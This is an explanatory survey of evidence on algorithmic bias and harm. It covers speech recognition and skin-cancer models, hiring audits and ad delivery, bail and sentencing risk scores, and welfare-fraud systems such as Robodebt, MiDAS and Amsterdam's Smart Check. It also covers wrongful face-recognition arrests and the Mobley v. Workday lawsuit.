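In a study published in 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues applied the same kind of test to speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They ran recorded interviews with Black and white Americans through the systems and measured the *word error rate*, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. The rate averaged 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers.

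To test whether differences in vocabulary or grammar caused the gap, the researchers also compared short phrases that speakers from both groups had said in identical words. The gap was just as large, which suggested that the problem was in the part of the software that turns sound into words. That part had probably learned from too few recordings of Black speakers.

Raman and colleagues still wrote in 2025 that speech recognition consistently works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, citing the 2020 study. Companies have updated their systems since then, so the 35 and 19 percent figures don't show how current products perform. Where the gap persists, its effect depends on how people use the transcript. A misheard word in a dictated shopping list does little harm, but Raman and colleagues warn that errors in a court transcript could become part of the official record.

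Buolamwini and Gebru had noted that checking whether skin cancer software worked on dark skin required test images that recorded skin type. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published such a set in 2022, using photos of skin conditions diagnosed from tissue samples. Three existing models did worse on dark skin than on light. When the researchers trained models further on the new images, the gap closed.

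The laboratory diagnoses mattered because dermatologists, who often label the photos used to train such models, also did worse on dark skin when they judged the same photos. If the test had used their opinions as the right answers, it would have counted some of the models' mistakes as correct. The photo set can't show how a model would handle the harmless moles that people might photograph with a phone, because doctors only take tissue samples from spots that concern them.

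### The matched-pair test

In each of these tests, the groups' photos or recordings might differ in some way the researchers overlooked. A matched-pair test avoids this problem because only the signal of group membership differs. For example, a researcher might send two equivalent applications to each of 1,000 employers, one under a typically white name and one under a typically Black name.

| Employer's response | Employers |
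|---|---|
| Called both applicants | 80 |
| Called neither | 870 |
| Called only the applicant with the white name | 35 |
| Called only the applicant with the Black name | 15 |

The callback rates are 11.5 and 9.5 percent, a gap of 2 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 50 employers who treated the two applicants differently. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, call such cases *discordant pairs* and use them to test whether a gap could be due to chance. If names made no difference, the 50 pairs would split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would happen by chance less than once in 100 such experiments.

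In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They assigned white-sounding and Black-sounding names at random, so the two groups of applicants were equally qualified on average. Employers called back 9.7 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5 percent of those with Black-sounding names. Better qualifications also raised callbacks less for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

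Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies for a study published in 2022. Employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with white names. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. The gap varied widely between companies, and about a fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. A market-wide average can therefore greatly understate discrimination at the worst companies.

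The design has limits even when the pairs match perfectly. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and an employer may not notice the racial signal. A callback is also only the first step towards a job, and researchers can't study the later steps because the applicants don't exist.

### Adverts that depend on a name

For a study published in 2013, Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for more than 2,000 real people's names on Google and on the Reuters news site and recorded the adverts that appeared. Many were for a company that sold public records. Some of its adverts were neutral, while others suggested that the person had an arrest record, whether or not the company had one on file. On the Reuters site, which showed adverts supplied by Google, names given mostly to Black babies were 25 percent more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest.

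An employer who looked up an applicant might have seen such an advert, but Sweeney did not test whether anyone lost a job because of one. The advert could be a representational harm even if no employer saw it, since it linked Black names with crime.

She also couldn't tell who was responsible. The advertiser told her that it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. Google's software learned which wording attracted the most clicks, so it might have picked up the pattern from people who searched for Black names and clicked more often on the arrest adverts. The advertiser, Google and its users could each have contributed, and an outsider running searches sees only the combined result.

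### Who gets to see an advert

In later studies, researchers separated these causes by placing adverts themselves. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform then decides which members of that audience see the advert. It runs an automated auction for each advertising space, and an advert's chance of winning depends on the advertiser's bid and the platform's prediction of how relevant the advert is to the user.

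For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), researchers ran adverts at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and changed only the content. An advert about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 80 percent men, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90 percent women. Targeting and budget could not explain the difference because they were identical, and rival advertisers and the mix of people online should have affected both adverts in much the same way.

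To check whether users had caused the difference by reacting to the pictures, the researchers repeated the test with almost completely transparent images, which looked blank to people but which software could still process. The audiences split by sex much as before, so the platform must have been choosing them based on its own automated analysis of the images.

With everything else the same, adverts with smaller budgets also reached audiences with a larger share of men, presumably because competing advertisers had made women more expensive to reach. An advertiser with little money could therefore end up with a mostly male audience without intending it.

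Facebook told advertisers their viewers' sex and region but not their race, so the researchers used region to infer race. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They then swapped the regions and ran the adverts again to make sure that local differences didn't explain the results.

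The adverts for every job used the same targeting. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber work reached an audience that was 90 percent men and 72 percent white, those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent women, and those for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75 percent Black.

In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann addressed the possible defence that a platform is only predicting who would be interested in or qualified for a job. They paired jobs that require the same qualifications but have different workforces. Domino's delivery drivers are mostly men, for example, while Instacart's are more often women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advert than for the Instacart one. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn, so automated delivery doesn't inevitably produce this skew.

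In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed to build a system to reduce such disparities in housing adverts. Two years later, Imana and colleagues found that Meta was showing adverts for certain for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than it was showing adverts for comparable public colleges.

Delivery studies measure who saw an advert, but they can't measure how many people missed out on a job or a home as a result. Some of the women who never saw the lumber advert would not have wanted the work, and others may have heard about it elsewhere. To count the losses, researchers would need employers to supply records of who applied and whom they hired.

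## What happened when scores were given to judges and caseworkers

The 8-point racial gap that Arnold and colleagues measured in New York was in a model's recommendations, which no judge had seen. Judges who received such recommendations might follow them, ignore them, or override them more often for one group than for another, so the gap in who goes to jail could be smaller or larger than 8 points.

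Comparing counties that use a score with counties that don't is a poor way to measure the score's effect, because a county that adopts a score has often changed its bail policy in other ways too. Comparing the same county before and after it adopts a score has a similar weakness. Better evidence comes from a trial in which cases are randomly chosen to come with a score. Without such a trial, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event, such as a new law, changes what judges see in some cases but not in others.

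### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates defendants using their age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not their race or sex. It produces one score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Local rules turn these into a bail recommendation.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report early results from what they believe was the first randomised trial of such a score in real courts. Staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order and prosecutors couldn't see which came next, so whether the judge received the score was effectively random.

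The early results cover 1,891 people who came before a judge in the trial's first year, each followed for 12 months. A signature bond releases a defendant on a promise to return to court, while a cash bond requires a deposit first. These percentages come from the paper's counts.

| | Judge had no PSA | Judge had the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, all defendants | 74.8% | 74.4% |
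| White defendants | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white defendants | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The score barely changed judges' decisions or what defendants did afterwards. The racial gap in signature bonds was 3.9 points without the PSA and 1.3 points with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12 points with the PSA, but Imai and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive. A trial of this size could have missed a true overall effect of three or four points.

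Judges may have learned little from the score. In every case they had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's record, job and family.

*Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of research on risk scores in court, reports that judges who had the PSA followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. But judges without the PSA made almost the same decisions, so judges would presumably have made most of the recommended decisions anyway. The review also describes a 2025 analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who found that the PSA's recommendations would have been wrong more often than the judges were. In particular, judges following them would have required cash bail from more people who went on to commit no new crime.

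### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing score

Kentucky's judges were already receiving risk scores when a new law in June 2011 recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Court staff added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions and told the judge by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The score stayed the same under the new law, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

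The recommendation was far more lenient than judges had been. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), about 90 percent of cases qualified for release without money bail, but judges had been granting it in only 32 percent.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Relative to the high-risk group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a starting level of 31 percent. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of this rise might come from judges who had not previously asked for it. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

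Albright argues that the law changed who would take the blame. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but can't see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After 2011, a judge could say that the legislature had recommended release.

In a 2024 draft, Albright found that the recommendation helped white defendants more, raising their rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points, compared with 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. In practice they were 9.3 points less likely to get it. The 2025 version leaves this comparison out of its main text, so the figures by race given here come from the earlier draft.

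Most of the difference arose between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less. Suppose two judges each grant lenient bail to 30 percent of defendants before the law takes effect. One sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants and afterwards grants it to 50 percent. The other sees 500 of each and afterwards grants it to 35 percent. Across the two courts, 45 percent of white defendants and 36 percent of Black defendants now get lenient bail, although neither judge treats the two groups differently.

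Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection. But the statistical link with the share of Black defendants becomes uncertain after accounting for whether a county is rural, so something else about cities could explain it.

### Judges who override the score

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to try to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the score. An earlier version of the study, from 2019, reports longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. Yet Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in incarceration and no gain in public safety.

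Judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways, such as treating young defendants more leniently, which suggests they had aims other than preventing crime. In simulations, strictly following the recommendations reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Defendants' race also predicted when judges departed from the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, these departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants, possibly because of bias among judges.

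Whether an override is a mistake depends partly on how many people the judge wants to release. A lenient judge's defendants will get into more trouble than a strict judge's, even if both are equally good at predicting behaviour. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 70 with the lowest scores instead. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they compared stricter and more lenient judges, much as Arnold and colleagues had done.

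In one large mid-Atlantic city, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding on bail, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The study included only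 62 judges, so its findings about the best 10 percent are based on about six people.

The result doesn't contradict the finding that Wisconsin's judges beat the PSA, because the tools, courts and measures of error differed. But it makes it hard to say in general whether judges improve on scores.

### How large the effects usually are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite an earlier review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending but rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias. Another review, of 21 articles, found little evidence that scores had widened racial gaps and also noted a shortage of good studies.

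Their review has gaps, most of which they acknowledge. They did not search the literature systematically, most of the research comes from the United States, and the stronger studies cover only a few tools. They also leave out Albright's work and Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same Kentucky law. These omissions matter because a 15-point rise in lenient bail is more than a modest effect.

A recommendation may have a larger effect only if it differs from what judges already do. Wisconsin's judges released about three quarters of defendants on a signature with or without the PSA, whereas Kentucky's legislature was asking for a drastic change. Albright cites a similar case in immigration enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. But the agency changed the risk predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not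 explain the whole fall.

### Child-protection screening

In child protection, staff discretion has sometimes narrowed a racial gap. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared four years of the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percent under the score alone, but it was 9 percent with staff making the decisions. In interviews, staff said they looked at a family's whole situation and corrected for what they saw as the score's limitations.

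Staff may also notice when a score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the before-and-after study of child-protection screening, used a technical fault that had made the software display some incorrect scores. Screeners were less likely to follow those scores, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval.

An investigation can protect a child or put an innocent family through an ordeal, so fewer investigations of Black families could help or harm their children. *Better Together* is more informative on this point because it was the field experiment that measured harm to children directly.

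### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias as well as its software, which agencies rarely do. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Officials knew that earlier Dutch systems had gone badly wrong, most notoriously in the national childcare benefits scandal, and wanted to show that a city could do this fairly. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, Rotterdam had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

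The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam gave the reporters several versions of the model, along with data on how it had scored real applicants, so they could check many of the city's findings.

Under the existing system, caseworkers send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, but they can delay payments that people badly need. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more real errors.

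The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, also mentions income and housing. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so any mistakes that investigators had made more often with one group could end up in the labels.

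The city defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigations across groups. In May 2022 its analysts found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias.

| Who or what chose the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
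|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, tested in 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

To correct the first model, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. Suppose 60 of 100 past applicants with several addresses had made errors, and 40 of those 60 had a non-Western nationality. If each of the 40 counts as half a case, the weighted total is 40 errors in 80 cases, and the apparent error rate for people with several addresses falls from 60 to 50 percent.

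The reweighted model passed the city's test for nationality bias and appeared 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of some groups, such as migrant women. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had already asked the city to stop, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

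The city went ahead with a pilot, which ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a person also reviewed each one. The model flagged more applicants instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at finding those who needed a closer look. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The reporters found that it also disproportionately flagged applicants with children, a group the city had not checked.

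Nobody has established why the bias reversed. One possible reason is that the developers trained and adjusted the model on people officials had already chosen to investigate, while in the pilot it scored ordinary applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications yield few wrongful flags in each group when split by nationality and sex.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

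Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". As of September 2025, the city still stated in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did, although the pilot results did not support this.

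### Scores alone and human review

The scores alone would have understated the racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions and overstated the gap in Allegheny's investigations. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". This claim seems too strong where nobody intervenes, as when a platform chooses who sees a job advert, or where staff rarely correct the score, as with the doctors who used the hospital cost score.

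After Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of that score, the manufacturer replied that the score was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients. Amsterdam similarly planned for three employees to handle a flagged application before anyone lost a benefit. Neither arrangement guarantees much. An agency that relies on human review would need to check, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers, how often reviewers make mistakes with each group, with and without the score.

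Human review can also miss people whom a score fails to flag. If a sick Black patient's low medical bills put her below the hospital's cut-off for a doctor's review, the system gave doctors no reason to look at her case.

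## Inquiries, court cases and press investigations

Judges, public inquiries and reporters usually start with people who have already been harmed and work back to the cause. They can name victims, add up losses and sometimes force an agency to hand over its internal papers, but they rarely have a comparison group or a count of everyone the system handled. Researchers who run trials compare hundreds or thousands of cases but seldom learn what a decision did to any one family.

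### Robodebt in Australia

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what a person earned that fortnight. The tax office's income figures cover longer periods. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which began as a pilot in early 2015, the welfare agency compared the two. When it found an unexplained difference, it calculated some debts by averaging the tax office's figure, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

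Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in half a year of work, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. If that income would have reduced her benefit by A$450 per fortnight, the agency bills her for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

Averaging is accurate for people whose earnings never change, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Recipients had to prove the agency wrong, and sometimes needed old payslips to do it because the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

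An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. In 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

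The commission could compel witnesses and demand documents. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging did not fit the law. The proposal to cabinet still said that no new law was needed. An outsider with some payslips could have found the arithmetic mistake but not the lawyers' warning. In 2023 the commission concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that agencies publish their algorithms and business rules so that independent experts could check them.

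### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud without human review. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. It also spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same error as Robodebt on a smaller scale. When the records didn't match, the agency sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could find her guilty of fraud.

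At the time, state law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest. A person accused through MiDAS of wrongly collecting $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

The Michigan case is unusual for this kind of evidence because it includes error rates. After claimants sued, the agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them on its own, and about 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which about 44 percent were wrong. The difference suggests that removing staff led to more errors, although the two sets of cases may not have been equally difficult. The 44 percent error rate also suggests that staff involvement was a poor safeguard.

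The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could also seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. For years, officials and judges read the law as all or nothing. If a mother's childcare cost €15,000 and the state paid €12,000, she had to pay the other €3,000 herself. If she could prove that she had paid only €2,500 of it, she had to return the full €12,000. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

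From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to help choose which applications to check. The developers had trained it on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, staff who reviewed a flagged application could not see why the model had flagged it.

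Besides the families flagged by the model, investigators treated all parents who used certain childminding agencies as likely fraudsters. A parliamentary inquiry, in its December 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised each victim at least €30,000. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but about 70,000 have since applied for compensation, and more than half qualified.

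Statistics Netherlands reported that child-protection authorities had removed more than 1,000 children from families affected by the scandal. Without a comparison group, that count could not show that the scandal had caused the removals, as many people assumed. In 2022 the agency compared these families with others in similar circumstances and found no sign that the scandal had made removal more likely on average, though it may have done so in particular families.

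### Whether these were AI failures

Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, and neither scheme's false accusations came from machine learning. The Dutch model learned from data, but it only selected families for checks. The all-or-nothing rule that ruined them came from the authorities' reading of the law, and officials also applied it to families the model had never flagged.

All three cases count as algorithmic harm, but calling them AI failures is misleading, mainly because it suggests the wrong remedy. Better training data would not have fixed Robodebt, whose flaw was visible to anyone who read the formula. The flaw in the hospital cost score was much harder to see, and researchers found it only by comparing scores with patients' health.

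The benefit cases are better evidence about how agencies use automation. Robodebt and MiDAS both made it easy for agencies to accuse people and hard for those people to contest the accusations. An agency could do the same with a far more accurate model, and the people it wrongly accused would have the same trouble clearing their names.

### Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) counted 15 people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested by US police after a false facial recognition match, up from 14 in April. The June count probably leaves out at least one more person, Alain Vizcay Osorio, since police arrested him over a bad check in Kentucky and that state is not on the ACLU's list.

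Police accused Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's employee had run grainy surveillance photos through face recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant worker then picked him out of a photo lineup. According to the ACLU, which represents him, police did not tell the court that a restaurant employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's car near the restaurant. Prosecutors dropped the charges.

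The lineup was not independent confirmation of the match. Because the software selects similar faces, an innocent person it picks will usually resemble the suspect more than the other people in the lineup do, so a witness is likely to choose him too. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that at least seven of the 14 wrongful arrests known by April followed lineups of this kind.

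Police also overlooked obvious differences. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, where she had never been. Detectives hadn't checked whether she could have been in Maryland, though her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time.

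Warrant applications can hide the role of facial recognition software. A Louisiana sheriff's office attributed its identification of Randal Quran Reid to "a credible source", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The office had also obtained warrants against two other people for the same theft. Reid's lawsuit ended in a $200,000 settlement.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 15 cases, because most police departments don't publish how many searches they run or what the searches lead to. A Washington Post investigation, summarised in the AI Incident Database, found that Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Police told fewer than 7 percent of the defendants that they had used the technology. Defendants can't complain about a search they don't know about, so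 the known cases are a minimum.

Most of the people in the known cases are Black, though several, including Kimberlee Williams and Dillon, are white. This pattern fits the higher false positive rates that NIST has measured for some groups, but the count can't show how much of it comes from the software. If police ran 800 searches for Black suspects and 200 for white ones, and 1 percent of each led to a wrongful arrest, eight of the ten people arrested would be Black even though the error rate was the same for both groups.

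Better police procedure could prevent many of these arrests even if the software kept making mistakes. Detroit police wrongly arrested another man, Robert Williams, and under a settlement with him, officers can no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law.

A written policy isn't enough if officers ignore it. In Osorio's case, the department already had a policy that matches were only leads and could not establish identity on their own. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

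### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap in his own marriage. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card.

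The department published its findings in March 2021, after analysing data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, reviewing the bank's records and looking into individual complaints. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, either deliberate or through disparate impact. Women generally got the same outcomes as men with similar credit records. The bank could explain the disputed decisions by factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for instance if one has mostly used cards in the other's name. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

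The finding is strong evidence against the accusation people made, because the regulator had hundreds of thousands of applications to compare, while one couple's credit limits are a single comparison. But the inquiry covered only New York applicants, and the regulator did not publish the data for others to check. It also did not try to determine whether the credit records reflected past unequal treatment, though it acknowledged that wider disparities in access to credit persist.

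Comparing women and men with similar credit records can also miss a difference in how well those records predict repayment. Women may repay more reliably than men with the same score, as Coots and colleagues later found on a personal loan platform. A bank that treated the two alike would then underestimate how likely the women were to repay.

### Disparate impact and *Mobley v. Workday*

US courts developed the doctrine of disparate impact in employment cases. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for its better jobs. The requirement excluded a larger share of Black applicants, and the company could not show that it was related to job performance. The workers did not have to prove that the company meant to discriminate.

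Suppose screening software passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants on to a recruiter but only 180 of 1,000 equally qualified Black applicants. Black applicants pass at 60 percent of the white rate, and federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything below 80 percent as a warning sign. The employer must then show that the screening is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicants win if they identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it. Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

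*Mobley v. Workday* applies this doctrine to a software company instead of an employer. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's recruiting tools and been rejected every time. According to the trade publication HR Dive, he inferred that software had made the decisions because many rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night. Other plaintiffs have since joined him. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age discrimination claims go forward on behalf of a potentially enormous group of applicants.

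Lin ruled on further disputes on June 22, 2026. The table is based on the account by Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

| Claim | After the June 2026 ruling |
|---|---|
| Race, sex and age discrimination under California law | Goes ahead, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California |
| Disability discrimination against Jill Hughes, through clues such as medical leave | Goes ahead |
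| Race discrimination against FaithLinh Rowe as an Asian American | Dismissed, because she had not asked permission to add it |
| Liability of Workday as an employer, for using the tools in its own hiring | Dismissed for a similar reason |

Mobley's original federal claims about race, age and disability had survived earlier rulings and were not at issue. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

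None of this is a court finding that Workday's software discriminates. A company that asks a judge to dismiss a case argues that it should win even if everything in the complaint is true, so the judge assumes the plaintiffs' facts without testing them. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" Workday calls the claims false. It says that its tools consider only job qualifications, that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

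Mobley's own experience can't settle the matter. If an ordinary applicant has a 3 percent chance of getting past the first stage, and each application is independent of the others, about one in 20 people who send 100 applications will be rejected every time. A midnight rejection suggests automation, but the cause could be a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence. To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need the pass rates of different groups, which are in the records of Workday and its customers. If the case continues, they can use the court's powers to obtain those records.

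### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported Mobley earlier in his case and had cited its own guidance on algorithms in hiring. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted that guidance. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

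In 2026, the government rewrote the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", since 1977, but the new version states that the Act provides for no such test. Neutral criteria now count as discrimination only if a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected trait, intending to help or hurt people on that basis.

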